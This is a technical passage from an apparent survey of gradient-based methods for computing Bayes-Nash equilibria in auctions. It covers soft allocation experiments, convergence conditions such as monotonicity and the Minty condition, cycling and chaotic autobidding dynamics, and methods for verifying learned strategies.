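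Kohring and colleagues suggest choosing T so that the error from smoothing is about as large as the error from sampling. Their default batch of 262,144 auctions estimates expected utility to within about 0.0001, and the computer can't detect a smoothing error below that. They also tested which temperature brings the learned bids closest to equilibrium in a first-price auction:

| Auctions per batch | Best temperature | Distance from equilibrium |
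|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.024 | 0.0177 |
| 16,384 | 0.012 | 0.0044 |
| 262,144 | 0.009 | 0.0044 |
| 4,194,304 | 0.009 | 0.0042 |

Larger batches reduce sampling noise, which allows a lower temperature, but increasing the batch beyond about 16,000 auctions hardly improves the result. The smoothed estimate had lower variance than neural pseudogradient ascent at every temperature above 0.002. Reducing the temperature further would lose this advantage to correct an error that is already small.

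### The experiments of 2023

In their main test, Kohring and colleagues compare soft allocation, at a temperature of 0.01, with neural pseudogradient ascent and REINFORCE. Bidders compete for one, two, four or eight items sold in separate, simultaneous auctions, under first-price or second-price payment. Their values for the items are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. All bidders share one network with two hidden layers of ten nodes. Each method learns for 2,000 rounds, and the results are averages over five runs.

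Because the items don't affect each other's value, the equilibrium is to bid on each one as if it were the only item for sale. This gives an exact answer to compare with. The root mean squared distance between the learned bids and the equilibrium bids was:

| Payment rule | Items | Neural pseudogradient ascent | REINFORCE | Soft allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
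| First-price | 2 | 0.013 | 0.041 | 0.008 |
| First-price | 4 | 0.028 | 0.064 | 0.015 |
| First-price | 8 | 0.104 | 0.187 | 0.036 |
| Second-price | 1 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.004 |
| Second-price | 2 | 0.018 | 0.082 | 0.007 |
| Second-price | 4 | 0.043 | 0.140 | 0.029 |
| Second-price | 8 | 0.214 | 0.320 | 0.074 |

With the same number of rounds for every method, soft allocation came closest to equilibrium in every case. It was also 15 to 20 times faster per round than neural pseudogradient ascent. With one item and first-price payment, a round took 0.009 seconds instead of 0.155, so 2,000 rounds took about 18 seconds instead of five minutes. REINFORCE was as fast as soft allocation or slightly faster.

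Kohring and colleagues also estimated the most that a bidder with any value could gain by changing their bid. They tried about a thousand alternative bids for each of about a thousand values against a million draws of the rivals' values. With one item and first-price payment, REINFORCE had the lowest estimated loss, at 0.003, compared with 0.004 for soft allocation and 0.005 for neural pseudogradient ascent.

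The difference between 0.003 and 0.004 is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.002 for soft allocation. Utility is also nearly flat around the best bid, so small errors in the bid barely change this measure. In the running example, bidding 0.42 instead of 0.40 lowers utility by only 0.0008. With eight items, the estimated losses under first-price payment were 0.034 for soft allocation, 0.127 for neural pseudogradient ascent and 0.331 for REINFORCE.

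The second-price results are weaker evidence than they appear. To avoid bad starting points, Kohring and colleagues first trained every network for 50 rounds to bid its true value, which is already the equilibrium in a second-price auction. The experiments therefore test how well each method keeps and refines a nearly correct strategy more than whether it could find one from a distant starting point.

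The experiments also leave out bidders who value two items more together than apart, as Lex did with the apple and the banana, although indivisibility causes the most trouble in markets with such bidders. Neural pseudogradient ascent had already handled one such bidder, the global bidder who wants both items, because it treats the auction as a black box. Soft allocation would need a new rule, because half shares of the two fruits don't determine how much Lex should value them. He would get the pair half the time if one coin toss decided both fruits, but only a quarter of the time with separate tosses.

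Applying softmax to complete allocations would remove this ambiguity, but four bidders and eight items already have 65,536 possible allocations. Kohring's dissertation leaves open whether and how the method extends to auctions where people bid on bundles. Kohring and colleagues mention similar results for risk-averse bidders and correlated values but don't give the figures. Because all bidders shared one network, the tests could only find equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy.

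### Later methods

For small auctions, a grid can avoid the problem without neural networks. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022), whose final version by Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner appeared in 2025, allows only a finite set of values and bids. A strategy is a table with the probability of each value-bid pair. Expected utility is linear in a bidder's own probabilities, as in Nash's proof, so the gradient for each entry is the expected utility of that bid.

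In the running example, with bids in steps of 0.1, a bidder with value 0.8 expects a payoff of 0.30 from bidding 0.3, 0.32 from bidding 0.4 and 0.30 from bidding 0.5. The learner compares these payoffs and shifts probability towards 0.4, so it needs no derivative with respect to the bid. This method solves symmetric auctions in seconds, and there is a bound on the error from the grid. But with 100 possible values and 100 possible bids per item, the table grows from 10,000 entries for one item to 100 million for two.

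Equilibria of symmetric first-price auctions of one item can now be computed without a learning method. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (2026) describes strategies by cutoffs between permitted bids, as Athey does. The algorithm starts with a trial payoff for a bidder with the highest possible value, then works down through the bids, using binary search to find each cutoff from the one above it. The running time is polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy, so even a very precise answer is practical to compute.

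Gradients become harder to use when there are many bidders. *Learning Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Auction Games via Approximate Best Response* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that in a classic symmetric auction, the convergence rate of existing methods depends on the square of the number of bidders. One likely reason is that most bidders rarely win. With ten bidders and values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, someone with a value of 0.5 has the highest value only 0.2% of the time, so their bid has little effect on their utility. Huang and colleagues calculate the gradient from an analytic solution and have the learner minimise a measure of its distance from a best response. They prove that their method's convergence rate near an equilibrium doesn't depend on the number of bidders.

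Descendants of REINFORCE are also still used. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) studies takeover auctions in which one bidder's gain is the other's loss, and bidders can pay to learn more about the target company. Two policy-gradient methods, PPO and PPG, clearly beat the other neural-network methods tested. But in every game small enough to write out as a table, exact solvers were faster and more accurate.

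The most recent work uses equilibrium computation to design the auction itself. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (Ho, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to set the rules of an auction in which winners pay their bids, with the aim of increasing the seller's revenue. Changing the rules affects revenue both directly and indirectly, by changing how people bid in equilibrium. Calculating the indirect effect normally requires second derivatives of the bidders' payoffs, which can take too much computation to be practical.

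Ho and colleagues estimate the indirect effect by solving the bidders' game twice, once unchanged and once with a small multiple of the seller's objective added to every bidder's payoff. If the bidders influence each other symmetrically, the shift in equilibrium bids divided by the size of the addition gives the indirect effect. If they don't, this calculation uses a matrix where it should use the transpose, and Ho and colleagues construct a different auxiliary game to correct the error.

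In their experiments, this method converged faster than methods that use second derivatives or only payoffs, and it coped better with additional bidders. The auctions it designed earned nearly as much as benchmark auctions in which bidders have no reason to misstate their values. These auctions choose the winner at random, with probabilities that depend on the bids. If those probabilities vary smoothly, the soft allocation is the auction's actual rule, so there is no original rule to recover by lowering a temperature. The convergence proof also assumes that the bidders' game is strongly monotone, which ensures that it has exactly one equilibrium.

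## Whether gradient learning reaches equilibrium once the game is smooth

Soft allocation gives each bidder a usable gradient, which shows how to improve against the rivals' current strategies. But the rivals are learning too, so their strategies change while the bidder adjusts to them.

This can prevent convergence even in a game without any jumps. Suppose player 1 chooses a number x and receives xy, while player 2 chooses a number y and receives −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Player 1's gradient is y and player 2's is −x, so if both take a step of size h at the same time, their new numbers are

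x′ = x + hy and y′ = y − hx.

Squaring and adding these gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, players who start at a distance of 1 are about 145 away after 1,000 steps. Smaller steps only slow the spiral, and in continuous time the players circle the equilibrium forever.

The extragradient method solves the problem in this game. Both players take a trial step, calculate their gradients there, and use those gradients to move from their original positions. Each step multiplies their distance from equilibrium by √(1 − h² + h⁴), which is about 0.995 for h = 0.1, so the players spiral inwards.

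### Monotonicity and the Minty condition

Let z be the list of all players' strategies and F(z) the list of their gradients, each taken with respect to the player's own strategy. At an equilibrium z*, no player can gain by a small move, so

F(z*)·(z − z*) ≤ 0 for every permitted z.

This is a variational inequality. It describes where learners can come to rest, but not whether they will get there. Two stronger conditions help with that. A game is monotone if

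(F(z) − F(w))·(z − w) ≤ 0 for all z and w.

With one player, this means that the payoff is concave. With several, it also limits how far the players' moves can reinforce each other. The Minty condition compares each point only with the equilibrium:

F(z)·(z − z*) ≤ 0 for every z.

The Minty condition means that the gradients never point away from the equilibrium. Every monotone game with an equilibrium z* satisfies it, which follows from setting w = z* in the definition of monotonicity and using the variational inequality.

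In the game with payoffs xy and −xy, F(z)·z = xy − xy = 0, so both conditions hold with equality. That is enough for extragradient methods to converge, but not for simultaneous gradient steps. If we subtract εx²/2 from player 1's payoff and εy²/2 from player 2's, F(z)·z becomes −ε(x² + y²), and simultaneous gradient steps converge if the step size h is below 2ε/(1 + ε²). For ε = 0.1, this bound is about 0.198.

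### First-price and second-price auctions

Learning programs have found equilibria in many auctions. Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues show that the first-price auction satisfies neither monotonicity nor the Minty condition, two properties that might explain these results. Their paper, *Beyond Monotonicity*, also appeared as *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (2023).

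Suppose there are two bidders with values uniform on [0, 1], and both use the same increasing bid function β. A bidder with value v wins with probability v, and the density of the rival's bid at β(v) is 1/β′(v). The previous section's formulas for the slope of interim utility then become

- (v − β(v))/β′(v) in a second-price auction;
- (v − β(v))/β′(v) − v in a first-price auction.

The second-price slope is positive when the bid is below the bidder's value and negative when it is above. Following the slope therefore always moves bids towards the bidder's value, so the Minty condition holds. Monotonicity still fails, because the slope can be very large where the bid function β is nearly flat. Many rivals then make almost the same bid, and a small increase beats them all. Bichler and colleagues show this by comparing the bid function 0.61v with one whose slope is only 0.09 over a third of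 its range.

In the first-price auction, the slope is zero at every value only if the derivative of vβ(v) is v, which gives the equilibrium β(v) = v/2. Unless the bid function becomes flat somewhere, a gradient learner can stop only at this equilibrium. But it might never stop, and the Minty condition fails even arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

A follow-up by Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2025), *The Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, gives the gradient for bid functions made of two straight pieces, with slope b₁ for values up to 1/2 and b₂ above that. In equilibrium, both slopes are 1/2. Suppose b₁ = 0.8 and b₂ = 0.2. Everyone with a value above 1/2 then bids between 0.4 and 0.5, so a slightly higher bid in that range beats many more rivals. The gradient is about 0.156 for b₁ and 0.125 for b₂, so both slopes rise. Because b₁ moves away from 1/2 faster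 than b₂ approaches it, the distance from equilibrium grows at first.

To prove convergence anyway, Bichler and colleagues use a Lyapunov function, which is a measure of error that falls along the learners' entire path. Theirs is

10(b₁ − 1/2)² + 26(b₂ − 1/2)².

The function gives more weight to errors in the upper slope, so it falls at (0.8, 0.2) even though the ordinary distance rises. In continuous time, gradient learning therefore reaches the equilibrium from every starting point, provided the slopes stay above some positive minimum. The function also falls at a rate at least proportional to the squared distance from equilibrium. If the gradient is slightly wrong, as it may be with soft allocation, the learners still end up close to the equilibrium.

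This proof covers only two bidders, uniform values and two-piece bid functions. For three and four pieces, Bichler and colleagues found Lyapunov functions numerically. They also ran gradient ascent on bid functions with up to sixteen pieces, using 100 random starting points for each number of pieces they tested. The bids consistently moved closer to equilibrium, but slowly when there were many pieces.

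Experiments on grids of values and bids give similar results. In *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, bidders learn by dual averaging. Each bidder adds up all past gradients and chooses the strategy that maximises this total minus a penalty, which keeps early strategies from being too extreme. With an entropy-based penalty, the bidder applies softmax to the total payoff each bid would have earned so far. Dual averaging found equilibria with different penalties, although neither monotonicity nor a Minty-type condition holds everywhere in the game on the grid.

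The error from the grid is bounded in this setting, but Kohring warns that games in general have no such guarantee, even as the grid becomes finer.

*Characterizing the convergence of game dynamics via potentialness* offers a statistical explanation for why auctions are learnable. In a potential game, all the players' gradients come from a single function, so the learners are in effect maximizing the same function. Potentialness measures how close a game is to being a potential game, and it predicted convergence well in experiments. It is much higher for first-price and second-price auctions than for all-pay auctions with known values, in which losers also pay their bids and no pure equilibrium exists.

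### What learners do on average

Other results concern a learner's regret, which is how much more it would have earned by making the best fixed bid in every round. Many simple algorithms ensure that average regret goes to zero, whatever the rivals do. If all bidders use such algorithms, the long-run distribution of their joint bids approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players' actions may be correlated, but nobody would gain by committing to one fixed action in advance. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* explains that a player could still gain by replacing one particular action with another whenever it comes up. A correlated equilibrium rules out those gains too.

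Low regret is therefore weaker than equilibrium, unless all coarse correlated equilibria are close to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, report that this closeness is guaranteed in first-price auctions only if the distribution function of values is concave, meaning that high values are never more likely than low ones. They call this condition restrictive.

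When values are fixed, more is known about mean-based learners, which rarely choose a bid if its average past payoff is clearly below that of the best bid. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First-Price Auctions* (2021) shows that convergence depends on how many bidders have the highest value. With three or more, the bids converge to a Nash equilibrium. With two, the average of past play converges, but the bids may not. With one, even the average may not converge.

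Ahunbay and colleagues remove this dependence for gradient ascent. In their model, values and bids are whole numbers, and each learner shifts probability towards bids with higher payoffs. Only the two bidders with the highest values need to learn this way, and the others can bid however they like as long as they stay below their values. If the two highest values are 100 and 90, average revenue approaches 90 and the bidder with value 100 wins almost every time. If the two highest values are closer together, average revenue is still at least the second-highest value minus 2.

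The proof shows that the learners eventually stop using low bids, one group after another. This isn't obvious, because in some games gradient ascent keeps using a strategy even when another is better whatever the rivals do. The result is about averages, so the bids may keep changing.

### Smooth markets

Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth markets*, describe a class of games in which gradient learners are easier to analyse. "Smooth" here means that payoffs are twice continuously differentiable, and has nothing to do with soft allocation. Player i has a strategy wᵢ and a payoff of

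fᵢ(wᵢ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(wᵢ, wⱼ), where gᵢⱼ + gⱼᵢ = 0.

The first term depends only on the player's own strategy. Each other term involves two players, and whatever one gains from it, the other loses. The game with payoffs xy and −xy is a simple example.

This structure helps because, in the test for monotonicity, player i's effect on player j's gradient cancels player j's effect on player i's gradient, which leaves only the curvature of each player's payoff in their own strategy. If every player's payoff is strictly concave in that player's own strategy, the game is strictly monotone.

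Concavity alone does not guarantee that gradient learning reaches equilibrium. Suppose one player chooses x and the other chooses y, with payoffs xy − εx²/2 and xy − εy²/2 for some small ε > 0. Each payoff is concave in the player's own number, but when one player chooses a larger number, the other gains more by increasing theirs. If they start at (1, 1), both numbers grow without limit.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove three results for smooth markets in continuous time:

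- A point where all gradients are zero is stable exactly when it is a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that any small deviation makes the deviating player worse off.
- Learners who start near a stable point converge to it, even if some learn faster than others.
- Learners cannot run off to infinity if returns diminish once strategies become large enough.

These results don't promise convergence in the game with payoffs xy and −xy, because a player who moves away from zero there loses nothing.

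An auction with soft allocation need not be a smooth market. In a two-player smooth market, the payments cancel when we add the payoffs, so the total is a function of one strategy plus a function of the other. Now consider a first-price auction with soft allocation in which both bidders value the item at 1. Their shares add up to 1 and together they pay the highest bid, so their total payoff is

1 − max(b₁, b₂).

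Raising b₁ from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces this total by 0.2 if b₂ is 0.2, but not at all if b₂ is 0.4. The total therefore can't be the sum of a function of b₁ and a function of b₂. Adding the seller as a third player doesn't help, because what one bidder pays the seller depends on the other's bid. Learners may still converge in such an auction, but these theorems don't prove that they do.

### Automated bidders that never settle

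Convergence is harder to achieve when bidders have budgets or must earn a minimum return on their spending. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, simulate an example from a 2024 paper by Renato Paes Leme and colleagues. Three advertisers compete in second-price auctions for three kinds of impressions:

| Impression | Usual winner | Who sets the price |
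|---|---|---|
| First kind | Advertiser 1 | Advertiser 3 |
| Second kind | Advertiser 2 | Advertiser 1 |
| Third kind | Advertiser 3 | Advertiser 2 |

Each advertiser raises their pacing multiplier when they spend less than their budget and lowers it when they spend more. If advertiser 1 bids more, advertiser 2 pays more and bids less. Advertiser 3 then pays less and bids more, which makes advertiser 1 pay more and bid less. The multipliers settle into a permanent cycle.

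This cycle arises because an advertiser's multiplier mainly affects what someone else pays. Jumps in allocation don't cause it, because spending changes smoothly with the multipliers. The winner's value is usually close to 2/3 and the other bidder's close to 1/3, but both vary continuously. If the values were exactly 2/3 and 1/3, small differences between the multipliers would grow as they went round the cycle, until they changed who wins.

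Yang and colleagues also prove that unstable bidding is costly. Let μₜ = 1/αₜ − 1, where αₜ is an advertiser's multiplier in auction t. If the advertiser's payoff varies smoothly enough with spending, their regret is at least

(σ/2) Σₜ (μₜ − μ̄)² + μ* × (unspent budget) − Δ.

Here μ̄ is the average of μₜ, μ* is the best fixed choice in hindsight, σ is a positive constant that reflects the smoothness, and Δ is at most the highest possible value of one item. In a permanent cycle, the first term keeps growing. In the simulations, every advertiser's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions, even when the step size was tuned to that number.

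No efficient algorithm can avoid this problem in every market unless PPAD-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms. If all advertisers had low regret and stayed close to their budgets, one could use their bids to compute an approximate pacing equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard. So under any efficient algorithm, at least one advertiser in some markets will have high regret or overspend substantially, even if the platform coordinates all the bids. In ordinary games without budget constraints, all players can have low regret even though Nash equilibria are hard to compute.

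*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) studies bidders who maximise the value they win while spending no more than that value. Each bidder raises their multiplier when value exceeds spending and lowers it when spending exceeds value. In continuous time, suitable auctions can reproduce the behaviour of Chua's circuit, a chaotic electronic circuit, to any desired accuracy. In a simulation, small differences between starting points grew by a factor of e about every seven units of time, which makes long-term prediction practically impossible.

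This construction uses reserve prices, auxiliary bidders and a carefully chosen range of items. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that two bidders and two items are enough for chaos with discrete steps, but only if the steps are large.

All these examples use second-price auctions. In first-price pacing, the multipliers minimise a single convex function, so once the allocation is smooth, small enough gradient steps always make progress towards the same minimum.

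### Checking learned strategies

Because the convergence theorems cover so few auctions, researchers usually check the learned strategies afterwards. The check should use the original auction, including its jumps, so that it is valid regardless of how the bidders learned or how accurate the soft allocation was.

The simplest check, which Kohring and colleagues used in their 2023 experiments, is to try a grid of alternative bids against a large sample of rival bids. A bidder's loss at a given value is the most the bidder could gain by switching bids, and averaging this loss over values gives the expected loss.

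In a first-price auction of one item with private values, searching such a grid finds a bid almost as profitable as the best one, because rounding the best bid up to the next grid point wins at least as often and raises the price paid by at most one grid step. With interdependent values, the search can miss a large gain. Suppose it is profitable to beat rivals who bid 0.302 but not those who bid 0.307. A grid with steps of 0.01 contains only bids that beat both groups or neither, so it excludes the best bid. With many items, grids also become impractical, both for this search and for learning.

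*Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) gives a bound on what the grid misses. Suppose the sample contains N auctions, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and every bid is within a distance w of a grid point. Let L be the steepest slope of the payoff between jumps, and let k be the largest number of sampled auctions that have a jump within w of the same bid. The difference between the best average payoff over all bids and the best on the grid is at most

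(1 − k/N)Lw + 2k/N.

With N = 10,000, L = 1, w = 0.001 and k = 60, the grid misses at most about 0.013. If many rivals make the same bid, k may be close to N, which makes the bound useless. The full theorem also accounts for sampling error and bounds the expected loss with high probability.

Losses may also be larger at values that the check didn't test. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018) bounds these losses for strategies that make the same bid throughout each interval of values. A fixed bid has a fixed chance of winning and a fixed expected payment, so its expected payoff is linear in the bidder's value. The best possible payoff is the maximum of such lines and is therefore convex. The loss is the difference between the two, so it is also convex, and inside the interval it can't exceed the larger of the losses at the ends.

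For example, suppose the rival's bid is uniform on [0, 0.5] and a bidder bids 0.4 whenever their value is between 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is zero at 0.8 and 0.005 at 0.9, so it is at most 0.005 for every value in between. This argument requires independent values, because the distribution of rival bids must not change with the bidder's own value.

In a series of auctions, bidders can also learn from earlier results, which makes strategies harder to check. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (2023) warns that strategies with a small loss in a simplified version of the game can have a much larger one in the full game. It bounds the loss in the full game by computing best responses at finitely many points and for finitely many states of the bidders' shared beliefs.
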